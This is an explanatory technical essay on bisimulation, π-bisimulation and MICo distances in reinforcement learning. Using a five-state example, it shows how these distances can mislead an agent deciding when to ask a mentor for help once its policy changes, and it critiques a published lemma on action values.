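# On-policy bisimulation and MICo distances when the evaluated policy changes

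## Judging a new state by its distance from known ones

A reinforcement learning agent learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. It seldom meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. A bisimulation metric measures this similarity. Two situations are close when the same actions earn similar rewards in both and lead to situations that are themselves close. The π-bisimulation distance and the MICo distance are variants that take less computation and compare situations under one fixed way of behaving. An agent with a human mentor could use any of these distances to decide when to ask for help, acting alone in situations close to ones it knows and asking in the rest. But a learning agent's behaviour keeps changing, and a distance based on its old behaviour may be a poor guide to what happens under the new one.

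### States, policies and values

The standard model of such a problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward r(x, u) for taking action u in state x, and a probability P(y | x, u) of arriving in state y afterwards. "Markov" means that the reward and these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Later rewards count for less because a reward k steps away is multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

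A policy π is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. The value V^π(x) is the expected discounted reward of an agent that starts in x and follows π. The action value Q^π(x, u) is the same quantity for an agent that takes u first and follows π from then on:

Q^π(x, u) = r(x, u) + γ Σ_y P(y | x, u) V^π(y)

An optimal policy gives every state the highest value that any policy can give it, and V∗ stands for those highest values.

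We use a five-state MDP with a discount factor of 0.9 throughout. We compare two of its states, s and t. The other three are absorbing, so the agent can never leave them.

| State | Action a | Action b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| s (known) | pays 0.5, leads to L | pays 1, leads to G |
| t (new) | pays 0.5, leads to L | pays 0, leads to H |
| L | pays 0.5, stays in L | pays 0.5, stays in L |
| G | pays 1, stays in G | pays 1, stays in G |
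| H | pays 0, stays in H | pays 0, stays in H |

Under the policy that always chooses a, L is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5, so s and t are each worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. But the action value of b is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 in s and 0 in t.

In greedy policy improvement, the agent switches in each state to the action with the highest Q^π. By the policy improvement theorem (*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, 2026), the new policy is at least as good as the old one in every state, and repeating the step leads to an optimal policy. Here one round is enough. The agent switches to b in s, since 10 > 5, and keeps a in t, since 5 > 0, so V∗(s) = 10 and V∗(t) = 5.

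That calculation assumes the action values are known. An agent that has never tried b in this state has to estimate b's value, and the obvious evidence is what b does in a state that looks similar.

### Acting alone or asking

The simplest rule for deference uses a distance d between states, a store of known states and a threshold ε. When the agent reaches a state, it finds the nearest known state. It acts alone if that state is within ε and asks the mentor otherwise.

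Versions of this rule are more than a decade old. In *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, García and Fernández (2014) gave their agent a memory of past states and the action taken in each. A state was "known" if some stored state lay within the threshold. Otherwise it was "unknown", and a safe but mediocre baseline controller took over. In *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (2014), the agent requested a demonstration when the nearest demonstrated state was farther away than three times the average nearest-neighbour distance in the data. According to the same paper, a classifier's confidence can't replace this distance check, because if the demonstrations form a ring, many classifiers are most confident in the empty middle, far from any demonstrated state.

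Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, proved that a rule of this kind can work even when some mistakes are permanent. In their motivating problem, "Heaven or Hell", one action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which without trying. G and H in the small example have the same two roles. Their agent first works out which action it would take alone. It then searches only the past questions where the mentor chose that action, and asks again if the nearest one is more than ε away from the current state.

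The proof assumes a property called local generalization. If the agent copies, in its present state, the answer the mentor gave in another state, its chance of avoiding catastrophe differs from what the mentor's own choice would give by at most a constant times the distance between the two states. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), notes that this approach is practical because the agent only has to compute distances, avoiding the heavy computation of Bayesian inference in complex environments.

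Lowering the threshold ε limits harm more tightly but can make the agent ask more questions. Plaut and colleagues give a bound on the harm beyond what the mentor would have incurred, and this bound is proportional to ε. Their bound on the number of questions includes a term that grows like 1/ε^n when states are points in n dimensions. They set ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) for a run of T steps, which is 0.01 for a million steps in two dimensions. With this choice, the bound on total extra harm and the fraction of steps on which the agent asks both fall towards zero as T grows, provided the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough to learn.

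All of this assumes a suitable distance, and finding one is the main difficulty. García and Fernández used Euclidean distance, acknowledged that it does not suit many problems, and limited their work to domains where it had already worked. Plaut and colleagues give the example of X-ray spots measuring 3 mm and 3.1 mm. These normally carry about the same risk of cancer, but if the risk jumped at 3 mm, a distance based on size alone would treat two very different cases as similar.

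A useful distance has to reflect what happens when the agent acts. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) points out that a distance that isolates every state lets nothing carry over from one state to another, while setting all distances to zero lets everything carry over but reduces accuracy. Under the threshold rule, the agent would ask in every new state with the first distance and never ask with the second.

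### The original bisimulation metric

*Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012), a 2004 conference paper that went online in 2012, introduced the first such distance for MDPs with rewards. It starts from bisimulation, a yes-or-no notion. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and has the same probability, from both, of leading to each class of bisimilar states. Transition probabilities usually come from estimates, and the slightest discrepancy between two estimates makes the states count as different. The paper therefore replaces the yes or no with a number that measures how much two states differ.

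That number is a pseudometric, which is a function d on pairs of states with three properties:

- d(x, x) = 0
- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

Unlike a true metric, a bisimulation metric can give distance zero to two distinct states, which is desirable when the states are equivalent. In *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, Castro (2019) describes a grid world with an exact copy stacked on top, where each move lands the agent on one of the two levels at random. The copy doubles the number of states but does not change the task, so each cell and its copy should be at distance zero.

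Since actions can have uncertain outcomes, the metric also has to compare probability distributions over next states. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which Ferns and colleagues call the Kantorovich metric. One distribution can be turned into the other by moving probability between states. Moving an amount m from x to y adds m × d(x, y) to a total, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible total. Suppose G and H are 10 apart and L is 5 from each. One action leads to G with probability 0.8 and to H with probability 0.2; another leads to G or L with probability 0.5 each. The smallest total comes from leaving 0.5 at G, moving 0.3 from G to L (0.3 × 5 = 1.5), and moving 0.2 from H to L (0.2 × 5 = 1), so the Wasserstein distance is 2.5. When both outcomes are certain, all the probability moves from one next state to the other, so the Wasserstein distance is the distance between those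 two states.

With W_d for the Wasserstein distance under d, the original bisimulation metric satisfies

d(x, y) = max over u of [ |r(x, u) − r(y, u)| + γ W_d( P(· | x, u), P(· | y, u) ) ]

The distance between two states is the largest value, across actions, of the gap in immediate reward plus the discounted distance between their next-state distributions. *Methods for Computing State Similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, a 2006 follow-up cited here as Ferns, Castro and colleagues (2012), adopted this scaling. The 2004 paper gives the reward gap a weight below 1 so that no distance exceeds 1. With a weight of 0.1, every distance in the small example would be a tenth as large.

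The unknown d appears on both sides of the equation, but exactly one function solves it. We can compute d by setting all distances to zero, putting them into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each round multiplies the worst-case error bound by γ < 1.

In the example all transitions are certain, so the sums are short. G and H differ by 1 in reward and never change, which gives d(G, H) = 1 + 0.9 × d(G, H), and so d(G, H) = 10. (The iteration climbs towards it: 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on.) L differs from G by 0.5, and from H by 0.5, so it lies 0.5 / 0.1 = 5 from each. For s and t there are two actions to check:

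- action a: |0.5 − 0.5| + 0.9 × d(L, L) = 0
- action b: |1 − 0| + 0.9 × d(G, H) = 1 + 9 = 10

The maximum is 10, so d(s, t) = 10. No two states in this problem can be farther apart, because rewards differ by at most 1 per step.

*Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) recasts the calculation as a game. A challenger picks the action that best exposes a difference between two states, and an opponent matches up the next states to hide it. The challenger collects the reward gap in each round. Starting from s and t, the challenger plays action b and collects 1, then collects 1 per round from the pair G and H, for a discounted total of 10. Playing action a would move both sides to L, leaving nothing to collect in later rounds.

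Taking the worst case over actions is a contested choice, since it counts actions no sensible agent would take, but it gives the metric its main guarantee. For any two states,

|V∗(x) − V∗(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

The proof follows value iteration, which computes V∗ by starting from zero and repeatedly giving each state the largest available sum of reward and discounted next value. Two maxima over the same actions differ by no more than the largest difference on any single action. If the values of next states never differ by more than the distance between those states, their averages differ by no more than the smallest average distance over all ways of matching the next states. So if the inequality holds before a round of value iteration, it holds after it. The same reasoning applies to each action separately, so when d(x, y) is small, every action has nearly the same optimal action value in both states,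 which justifies reusing in y an action that worked well in x.

In the example the inequality is 5 ≤ 10, and in general the distance can be much larger than the difference in value. Castro gives a pair of states with equal optimal values whose distance is as large as that value, because the good action in one is not the good action in the other. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric*, use a fixed-policy distance to measure novelty and give the agent a bonus for moving towards states far from the average of a training batch. They argue that distant states may differ a lot in long-term value. The inequality allows that but does not imply it, so the case for the bonus rests on their experiments, where the method beat recent alternatives on robot manipulation and maze tasks. The slack is less of a worry for deference, because a distance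 that is too large makes the agent ask the mentor an unnecessary question, while one that is too small lets it walk into H.

The original metric does well by that standard, because the agent in t asks whenever the threshold is below 10. But the metric is slow to compute, since each round requires solving a matching problem for every pair of states and each action. In the 2006 experiments of Ferns and colleagues, with discount 0.9, the exact method took 41 seconds on a grid world of 36 states and about 17 minutes on a 64-state problem, and it failed to finish on a grid world of 100 states.

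Computing this distance also requires information the agent may not have. The distance of 10 between s and t comes entirely from the rewards and destinations under action b. Under a, both states give the same reward and lead to the same place. The agent has only ever taken a, so it hasn't observed what b does and can't use this distance to judge whether t is familiar.

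## Two distances defined for one policy: π-bisimulation and MICo

An agent that has only ever taken action a cannot use the original metric, but it does know the rewards and next states that its own behaviour produces. In the paper with the doubled grid world, Castro defined the π-bisimulation distance, which compares two states using only the rewards and next states produced by one policy π. The MICo distance, introduced in 2021, also considers only one policy but replaces the Wasserstein distance with a plain average, so it takes much less computation and an agent can learn it from experience. The policy used in either calculation is called the evaluated policy.

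### The π-bisimulation distance

A policy may choose at random among several actions. Averaging over its choices gives each state one reward and one distribution over next states:

r^π(x) = Σ_u π(u | x) r(x, u)

P^π(y | x) = Σ_u π(u | x) P(y | x, u)

Here π(u | x) is the probability that π takes action u in state x. Once the policy is fixed, no decisions remain, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain with transition probabilities P^π and rewards r^π.

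Castro's definition starts from a yes-or-no relation, as the original one did. Two states are π-bisimilar if they have the same average reward under π and the same probability, under π, of leading to each class of π-bisimilar states. The distance that softens this relation satisfies

d^π(x, y) = |r^π(x) − r^π(y)| + γ W_d^π( P^π(· | x), P^π(· | y) )

where W_d^π is the Wasserstein distance under d^π itself. The maximum over actions has gone, and the averages over π's own choices stand in its place.

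As with the original metric, this equation has exactly one solution, and repeated rounds converge to it. Kemertas and Jepson (2022) show in *Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the iteration starts at zero, the error after n rounds is at most γ^n / (1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, this bound is about 0.05 after 50 rounds.

Castro's main reason for dropping the maximum is that the original metric is pessimistic. The distance between two states can be determined by an action that π never chooses, and Castro argues that such an action should not count. A second reason is that the original metric compares action a in one state with action a in the other, although the same label can have different effects in different states. In Castro's pair of states with equal optimal values but different good actions, the π-bisimulation distance is zero if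 π takes the good action in each.

Castro also grants that worst-case comparison is desirable for some purposes, such as guaranteeing safe behaviour. Deciding when to ask a mentor is close to that purpose, so the case for dropping the maximum is weaker for that decision than for predicting how much reward a policy will earn.

Kastner (2022) points out in *State similarity metrics in reinforcement learning* that neither relation implies the other. Under the policy that always takes a, the states s and t are π-bisimilar, but they are not bisimilar, because b does different things in them. States can also be bisimilar without being π-bisimilar. If we add an exact copy of s to the small example and let π take b in s and a in the copy, the two states are bisimilar, so their original distance is 0. Under π, however, one gives a reward of 1 and leads to G, while the other gives a reward of 0.5 and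 leads to L, so their π-bisimulation distance is 0.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 5. Their values under π are 10 and 5.

So the original metric limits differences in optimal value and can fail to limit differences in value under some other policy. The π-bisimulation distance has the guarantee that matches its definition:

|V^π(x) − V^π(y)| ≤ d^π(x, y)

Castro proves this by induction, as in the proof of the original metric's bound, but with averages over π's choices in place of the maxima. In each round, the values of x and y differ by at most the gap in average reward plus γ times the difference between the average values of their next states. For any way of matching the next states, that difference is at most the average distance between matched states, so it is at most the Wasserstein distance.

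In the small example, let π take b with probability e in both s and t, and a otherwise. The average rewards are 0.5 + 0.5e in s and 0.5 − 0.5e in t, a gap of e. From s the agent goes to L with probability 1 − e and to G with probability e; from t it goes to L with probability 1 − e and to H with probability e. In L, G and H both actions do the same thing, so these states keep their distances of 5, 5 and 10 under any policy. A cheapest matching leaves 1 − e at L and moves e from G to H, at a cost of 10e. Hence

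d^π(s, t) = e + 0.9 × 10e = 10e

The values under π are 5 + 5e and 5 − 5e, which also differ by 10e, so the bound is exact here. If the agent takes b one time in ten, both the distance and the value gap are 1.0.

### The MICo distance

Even with the policy fixed, each round requires computing a Wasserstein distance for every pair of states. Each of these computations takes time roughly cubic in the number of states |X|, so a full round takes on the order of |X|⁵ steps, compared with |X|⁵ times the number of actions for the original metric.

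A second obstacle is that the optimal matching depends on the whole distribution P^π, but an agent that is still learning has only samples from it. One observed next state from x and one from y are not enough to determine this matching, and estimates from samples are generally biased. Castro's sampling method avoids the problem by assuming deterministic transitions, which removes the need for matching.

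Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, removed the search for a matching altogether. A joint distribution over the two next states, which is what a matching amounts to, also goes by the name of a coupling, and MICo stands for "matching under independent couplings". It draws the next state of x and the next state of y independently and averages the distance between them:

U^π(x, y) = |r^π(x) − r^π(y)| + γ Σ_x′ Σ_y′ P^π(x′ | x) P^π(y′ | y) U^π(x′, y′)

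The two distributions from the previous section, one with G at 0.8 and H at 0.2 and the other with G and L at 0.5 each, have a Wasserstein distance of 2.5. Drawing a state independently from each gives G and L with probability 0.4 (contributing 2 to the average distance), H and G with probability 0.1 (contributing 1), H and L with probability 0.1 (contributing 0.5), and G twice with probability 0.4 (contributing 0). The average is 3.5, which is 1 higher than the Wasserstein distance because random pairing leaves less probability in place than the optimal matching does.

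This equation has the same form as the one for the value of a policy. U^π(x, y) is the expected discounted total of the reward gaps between two agents that follow π independently, one starting in x and the other in y. The gap at each step is the absolute difference between the average rewards of the two states they are in. Castro and colleagues formalize this with an auxiliary MDP whose states are pairs of states and whose reward is |r^π(x) − r^π(y)|. MICo is the value function of that MDP when π is applied to each state in the pair.

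The two distances also differ in who has a choice in the challenger-opponent game from the previous section. Under π-bisimulation, the policy selects the actions instead of the challenger, so only the opponent has a choice. Under MICo, neither player has a choice, and the distance is an average.

Averages take little computation. Castro and colleagues count |X|⁴ steps per round, because each of the |X|² pairs needs a sum over |X|² pairs of next states. The number of steps can be lower. Kemertas and Jepson write the averages for all pairs at once as the product of the transition matrix, the matrix of current distances, and the transposed transition matrix. Ordinary matrix multiplication computes this product in about 2|X|³ multiplications, or 2 million for 100 states.

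The value bound survives. The induction above works for any matching of the next states, and independent draws are one such matching. They can't cost less than the cheapest one, so for any two states

|V^π(x) − V^π(y)| ≤ d^π(x, y) ≤ U^π(x, y)

For s and t in the small example, the distance is 0 when both independent draws give L. With probability 2e(1 − e), one next state is L and the other is G or H, at a distance of 5. With probability e², the next states are G and H, at a distance of 10. The average distance is 10e(1 − e) + 10e² = 10e, so U^π(s, t) = e + 9e = 10e, the same as π-bisimulation. The two agree because the agent never moves from s to a state worse than L, or from t to a state better than L, so every matching of next states has the same average distance.

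### Learning MICo from samples

Because MICo is a value function, an agent can learn it with standard methods for estimating values. The simplest is temporal-difference learning, which nudges an estimate towards what a single observation suggests. Suppose the agent, following π, has seen a reward r and next state x′ from x, and a reward q and next state y′ from y. It updates its table of distances by

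U(x, y) ← (1 − α) U(x, y) + α ( |r − q| + γ U(x′, y′) )

where the step size α is a small number that shrinks over time. Castro and colleagues prove that the table converges to the MICo distance with probability 1 if the agent updates every pair infinitely often, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the reward depends only on the state.

The small example violates the last condition because b gives a higher reward than a in s and a lower one in t. If s is compared with an exact copy of itself, with e = 0.1 in both, the average rewards are equal, so the reward part of the MICo distance is 0. But in 18% of samples the policy takes b in one state and a in the other, and the observed rewards differ by 0.5, so the sampled absolute difference averages 0.09.

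Kastner shows that in such cases the update converges to a different distance, which uses the average gap between two sampled rewards instead of the gap between two average rewards. The new distance is never smaller than MICo, so it also bounds the difference in value. Unlike MICo, it also bounds the average difference between the discounted returns of two independent runs. Suppose one state always gives a reward of 0, another gives +1 or −1 with equal chance, and the discount factor is 0. Their MICo distance is 0, although the rewards an agent receives always differ by 1. The sampled version is therefore better for an agent that needs to distinguish random rewards from certain ones. Castro and colleagues mention another remedy, a distance between state-action pairs.

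### A state's distance from itself

Unlike a pseudometric, MICo does not always put a state at distance zero from itself. Castro and colleagues therefore introduce a weaker notion, the diffuse metric, with three axioms:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0
- d(x, y) = d(y, x)
- d(x, y) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, y)

The reason for the non-zero self-distance is that two independent runs of π from the same state can drift apart. In the small example, two runs from s end up in different places, one in L and one in G, with probability 2e(1 − e). Those states are 5 apart, so

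U^π(s, s) = 0.9 × 2e(1 − e) × 5 = 9e(1 − e)

and U^π(t, t) comes out the same. At e = 0.1 each self-distance is 0.81.

Self-distance measures how much the rewards under π vary from a state. It is zero when the path from the state under π is deterministic, but it can also be zero when the path is random, contrary to the "if and only if" stated by Castro and colleagues. In the doubled grid world, suppose π chooses one fixed direction in each cell, the same on both levels. Two runs from the same cell may land on different levels, but they collect the same rewards at every step, so the self-distance is zero. Randomness increases the self-distance only when it changes the average rewards along the way.

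The randomness can come from the policy as well as from the environment. In the small example, all transitions are deterministic, and the 0.81 arises only because π sometimes takes b. States therefore tend to have non-zero self-distances when an agent explores by sometimes acting at random. When both the transitions and the policy are deterministic, each state has a single next state, and MICo and π-bisimulation are equal.

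This causes a problem for the threshold rule. At e = 0.1, an exact copy of s is 0.81 from s, even though no state could be more familiar. The distance from s to L is 0.5, so s is closer to L than to itself, and an agent that returns to s with both states in memory would retrieve L as the nearest. By the triangle inequality, U^π(s, s) is at most twice the distance from s to any other state, so every state is at least 0.405 from s. With a threshold of 0.4, the agent would ask for help on every visit to s.

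### The reduced MICo distance

The obvious repair is to subtract the self-distances. The reduced MICo distance is

R^π(x, y) = U^π(x, y) − ½ U^π(x, x) − ½ U^π(y, y)

It puts every state at distance zero from itself, and the copy of s at distance zero from s. Castro and colleagues need it because they train a neural network to represent states as vectors whose separation reflects MICo, and the angle between a vector and itself is always zero.

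Because of the subtraction, the reduced distance no longer bounds the difference in values. For s and t, it is 10e − 9e(1 − e) = e + 9e². At e = 0.1 this is 0.19, while the values differ by 1.0. An agent with a threshold of 0.5 would ask in t if it used π-bisimulation or MICo, but would act alone if it used the reduced distance.

Castro and colleagues give their own counterexample, with two states and a single action. State x gives a reward of 1 and then leads to x or y with equal probability, and y gives a reward of 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, x has a value of about 1.8 and y has a value of 0. The MICo distance between them is about 1.82, and the self-distance of x is about 1.06. Subtracting half of x's self-distance from the MICo distance leaves about 1.29, well below the value difference of about 1.8.

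The triangle inequality can fail too. In the small example, G and L have zero self-distance, so the reduced distance between them is 5. But at e = 0.1 the reduced distance is 4.095 from G to s and 0.095 from s to L, a total of only 4.19. Kastner's thesis explains why. It assigns each state a vector, in a possibly infinite-dimensional space, and shows that the reduced MICo distance is proportional to the squared distance between these vectors. Squared distances need not obey the triangle inequality, but their square roots do. Here the square roots are 2.02 and 0.31 for the detour through s, which add up to 2.33, more than the 2.24 for the direct route.

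Experiments on random MDPs partly answer how much the lost value bound matters in practice. Castro and colleagues generated MDPs with random numbers of possible next states, random transition probabilities, and rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. For each MDP they sampled 100 random policies and averaged the distance minus the difference in value over all pairs of states. Kastner's version of the test used MDPs with 2 to 20 states. On average, the reduced distance still exceeded the difference in value, but by less than MICo and π-bisimulation, which both guarantee the bound.

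Kastner suggests that closeness to the value gap may matter more than a guaranteed bound. For rewards between 0 and 1, a distance that puts every two distinct states 2 / (1 − γ) apart satisfies the bound but is useless. Kastner's point is fair for learning to predict values. In another test by Castro and colleagues, features built from the reduced distance predicted values in a four-room grid world about as well as features built from π-bisimulation.

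But an average over all pairs is a poor measure of how often the bound fails, because slack on some pairs can offset violations on others. Each decision to ask for help depends on a single pair, the new state and its nearest known neighbour. An underestimate like 0.19 is therefore more dangerous than an overestimate, and the results on random MDPs don't show how common such underestimates are.

### The distances in between

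The Wasserstein distance allows every possible matching of next states, while MICo allows only independent draws. Kemertas and Jepson connect the two through Sinkhorn distances, which limit how far a matching can be from independence. The limit is on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the joint distribution of the two next states and the independent one, which is zero for independent draws and grows as the states become more dependent. A Sinkhorn distance with parameter ζ is the lowest average distance over all matchings whose divergence is at most 1/ζ.

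Substituting this for the Wasserstein distance in the equation for d^π gives a family of distances. When ζ is small enough, the limit excludes no matchings, and the result is π-bisimulation. As ζ goes to infinity, only the independent matching remains, and the result is MICo. Raising ζ leaves fewer matchings to minimize over, so the distances never decrease. Since π-bisimulation is already an upper bound on the difference in V^π, every member of the family is too.

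At e = 0.1, the self-distance of s falls as the limit rises. With a limit of 0, it is 0.81, the MICo value. With a limit of about 0.078 (using natural logarithms), the two runs can coordinate enough to halve the chance of ending up in different places, and the self-distance is about 0.405. Once the limit reaches about 0.325, which is the entropy of the next state (a measure of how unpredictable it is), the runs can coordinate perfectly and the self-distance is zero. Kemertas and Jepson prove that a Sinkhorn distance equals the Wasserstein distance once the limit reaches the entropy of the more predictable of the two distributions. The distance between s and t is 1.0 throughout the family because the choice of matching makes no difference there.

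Intermediate members are attractive because they can be computed quickly. The algorithm starts from a table of matching weights and alternately rescales the rows and columns until they sum to the right probabilities. The time per pair of states grows roughly as |X|² log |X|, compared with |X|³ log |X| in the worst case for an exact Wasserstein distance. The version Kemertas and Jepson used in their experiments has a setting that trades off speed and accuracy, and increasing it moves the result towards MICo.

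They tested how much the faster settings lose on problems with 200 states in 20 groups of equivalent states. The agent merged states that the distance placed close together, then improved its policy on the merged problem. With no limit on the number of merged groups, the setting had almost no effect on the policy's performance, although settings nearer to MICo needed more groups. With a limit of 30 groups, settings nearer to π-bisimulation grouped the states better and led to better policies. This advantage grew as they made the transitions more random.

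This is consistent with how self-distance works. The less predictable the next states are, the more of the MICo distance comes from independent runs diverging, and the less from differences between the two starting states. An agent therefore loses little by using MICo in a nearly deterministic problem, but in a very random one, MICo is likely to assign a large distance between a familiar state and itself.

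### The policy as an input

Each of these distances depends on two states and a policy. Changing the policy can alter the distance as much as changing one of the states, though the policy is easy to overlook because it is usually written as a superscript π. The table gives the distances between s and t for four values of e, the probability of taking b in each state.

| e | Difference in V^π | π-bisimulation and MICo | Self-distance of s and of t | Reduced MICo | Original metric |
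| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 2.25 | 2.75 | 10 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The rewards and transitions of the MDP are the same in every row. The original metric stays at 10 because its definition doesn't depend on a policy, while the π-bisimulation distance ranges from 0 to the largest value possible in this problem. An agent that stores a π-bisimulation distance of 1.0 between s and t therefore also has to store the policy it was computed for.

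## What a small distance says about actions the policy does not take

When the agent always chooses a (e = 0 in the table), the π-bisimulation and MICo distances between s and t are both 0. These distances are correct for this policy, because an agent that keeps choosing a earns the same from both states. But the action value of b is 10 in s and 0 in t, the largest difference possible in this problem.

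The guarantee misses this difference because it covers only V^π, which is an average of action values weighted by how often π takes each action:

V^π(x) = Σ_u π(u | x) Q^π(x, u)

A small distance means that V^π, the average of the action values weighted by π's action probabilities, is similar in two states. An action that π never takes has weight zero, so its value can differ by any amount between them. If π always takes the same action in both states, V^π is the value of that action, so a small distance means that the action is worth nearly the same in both.

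### One step of improvement

Suppose the agent asks the mentor for help in s, and the mentor takes b. The agent sees a reward of 1 and a move to G, and works out that taking b in s is worth 10. Greedy improvement then switches its choice in s from a to b.

A later run starts in t. The nearest known state is s, at distance 0, so the agent acts alone whatever its threshold. It treats t as s and takes action b, which earns nothing and leaves it in H permanently. Action a would have been worth 5.

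The mistake was to use the value of b in s as an estimate of its value in t. This does not contradict the policy improvement theorem, which assumes that the agent knows the true action values.

Searching only the past questions where the mentor chose b doesn't help either. Plaut and colleagues' agent, which searches this way, would find s at distance 0 from t and take b. Their proof assumes local generalization, which allows no difference in risk at distance 0. That assumption fails here because b leads to H with certainty in t but not in s.

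If the agent recomputed the distance for a policy that takes b in both states, it would get 10 and ask for help. But that calculation requires the reward and next state from taking b in t, and the agent has never seen either.

### Rare actions and balanced ones

Many agents explore by choosing at random a small fraction of the time, so few actions have a probability of exactly zero. But this exploration adds little to the distance. If an agent acts at random on 2% of steps and otherwise takes a, it takes b with probability e = 0.01. The distance between s and t is then 10e = 0.1, while the action values of b still differ by 10. The reduced MICo distance is even smaller, e + 9e² = 0.0109. With a threshold of 0.5, an agent that uses the π-bisimulation or MICo distance asks for help in t only if it already takes b more than 5% of the time.

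One correction is to divide the distance by the action's probability, which works in this case because 0.1 / 0.01 = 10. If π has the same action probabilities in both states and only one action's value differs between them, that difference is at most the distance divided by the action's probability.

The correction depends on an accurate distance, though, and small distances are hard to estimate from samples. With e = 0.01, there is a 37% chance that the policy never takes b in 50 visits to s and 50 visits to t. A table of MICo distances that starts at zero would then still show 0 for this pair, and dividing that by 0.01 would still give 0.

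The correction also fails when several actions differ and their differences cancel out. Let w be a state like s but with the two action labels swapped, so that a gives reward 1 and leads to G, while b gives reward 0.5 and leads to L. Under a policy that picks each action half the time, s and w have the same average reward and the same chances of leading to G and L. Their π-bisimulation distance is therefore 0, even though each action is worth 5 more in one state than in the other. Their MICo distance is 2.25, but so is the distance from s to itself, so it doesn't separate them either. Although the agent tries both actions often in both states, neither distance shows that b is the better choice in s and the worse one in w.

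Evaluating an optimal policy instead doesn't solve the problem. That policy takes b in s and a in w and earns 1 on every step from either state, so the distance between them is 0 under both definitions. This distance is correct for predicting value, as in Castro's pair of states with different good actions, but an agent that copies b from s to w gets a return of 5 instead of 10.

### A published claim about action values

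In their comparison of distances, Le Lan and colleagues make a stronger claim. Their Lemma 6 states that Q^π is Lipschitz with constant 1 in the π-bisimulation distance. A function is Lipschitz with constant K if its values at two points never differ by more than K times the distance between the points. For every action u, the lemma would therefore give

|Q^π(x, u) − Q^π(y, u)| ≤ d^π(x, y)

For action b in s and t, under the policy that always takes a, this inequality reads 10 ≤ 0.

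A difference in definitions does not explain the conflict. The paper's appendix defines the π-bisimulation distance as Castro does, with averaged rewards and transitions and no maximum over actions. The paper also does not use a weaker sense of "Lipschitz" for functions of a state and an action. It defines the distance between two state-action pairs as the distance between the states, plus 1 if the actions differ, so (s, b) and (t, b) are also at distance 0.

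The error is in the proof, which gives details only for Q∗ (the action values of an optimal policy) and the original bisimulation metric. It bounds the difference in Q∗ for one action by that action's reward gap plus γ times the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions. The original metric is the maximum of this sum over all actions, so it is at least as large as the sum for any one action. For Q^π, the proof contains only a statement that the result follows similarly.

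Part of the argument does carry over. Since d^π bounds differences in V^π, it is true that

|Q^π(x, u) − Q^π(y, u)| ≤ |r(x, u) − r(y, u)| + γ W_d^π( P(· | x, u), P(· | y, u) )

For b in s and t, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10, as it should be. The last step, from this sum to d^π(x, y), fails because the π-bisimulation distance averages over actions before it compares the states, so the sum for a single action can be larger than the distance. Lemma 6 therefore holds for Q∗ but not for Q^π.

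A matching corollary in the same paper, for the yes-or-no relation, claims that π-bisimilar states have equal action values under π. The states s and t are a counterexample to this too. Another proof in the appendix even includes the remark that V^π can be continuous when Q^π is not, because if a policy always takes one action, V^π depends only on the value of that action.

Castro's original result correctly limits the guarantee to V^π, as do the versions in Kemertas and Jepson and in the MICo paper by Castro and colleagues. But the summary table in Le Lan and colleagues lists Q^π as the function that π-bisimulation keeps continuous, and a reader who relied on it to decide when to copy an action could make the mistake described above. Their experiments are unaffected, because π-bisimulation was not among the six distances they tested.

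The next lemma in the paper offers a distance that does have the guarantee:

max over u of |Q^π(x, u) − Q^π(y, u)|

The smallest distance between states that bounds the difference for every action puts s and t 10 apart, but the agent has to know the value of b in t to compute it.

### Identical states that look different

Averaging over the policy's actions can also make a state look new when it is equivalent to a familiar one. Suppose s′ is an exact copy of s, but π takes b in s′ and a in s. As in the previous section, the π-bisimulation distance between them is 5, although the original distance is 0. More generally, if π takes b with probability p in s′ and q in s, the distance is 5|p − q|, which falls to 0 once the policy takes b in both states.

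*A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2023) explains the opposite mismatch. States that are not bisimilar can still be π-bisimilar, because the policy can weight the actions so that the averages agree, as it does in s and w.

A learning agent can easily choose different actions in identical states. It might update its policy one state at a time, so that it has switched to b in s′ but has not yet updated its choice in s. If it learns from camera images, it might also fail to recognize that two of them show the same situation against different backgrounds.

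Liao, Zhang and Yu (2023), in *Policy-Independent Behavioral Metric-Based Representation for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this can hold back learning. They consider agents whose neural networks use a π-bisimulation or MICo distance to learn vector representations of states. If the policy is poor, two states with similar optimal values can have very different values under it, so the network places them far apart. The agent then has to learn a better policy from these misleading vectors, which may take longer or leave it stuck at a locally optimal policy. For example, s and s′ both have an optimal value of 10, but the distance between them is 5.

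This argument shows that the problem can occur but doesn't establish how often. Liao and colleagues accept that both distances are good enough when the policy is fixed. Under π, s is worth 5 and s′ is worth 10, so a distance of 5 is exactly right for predicting rewards.

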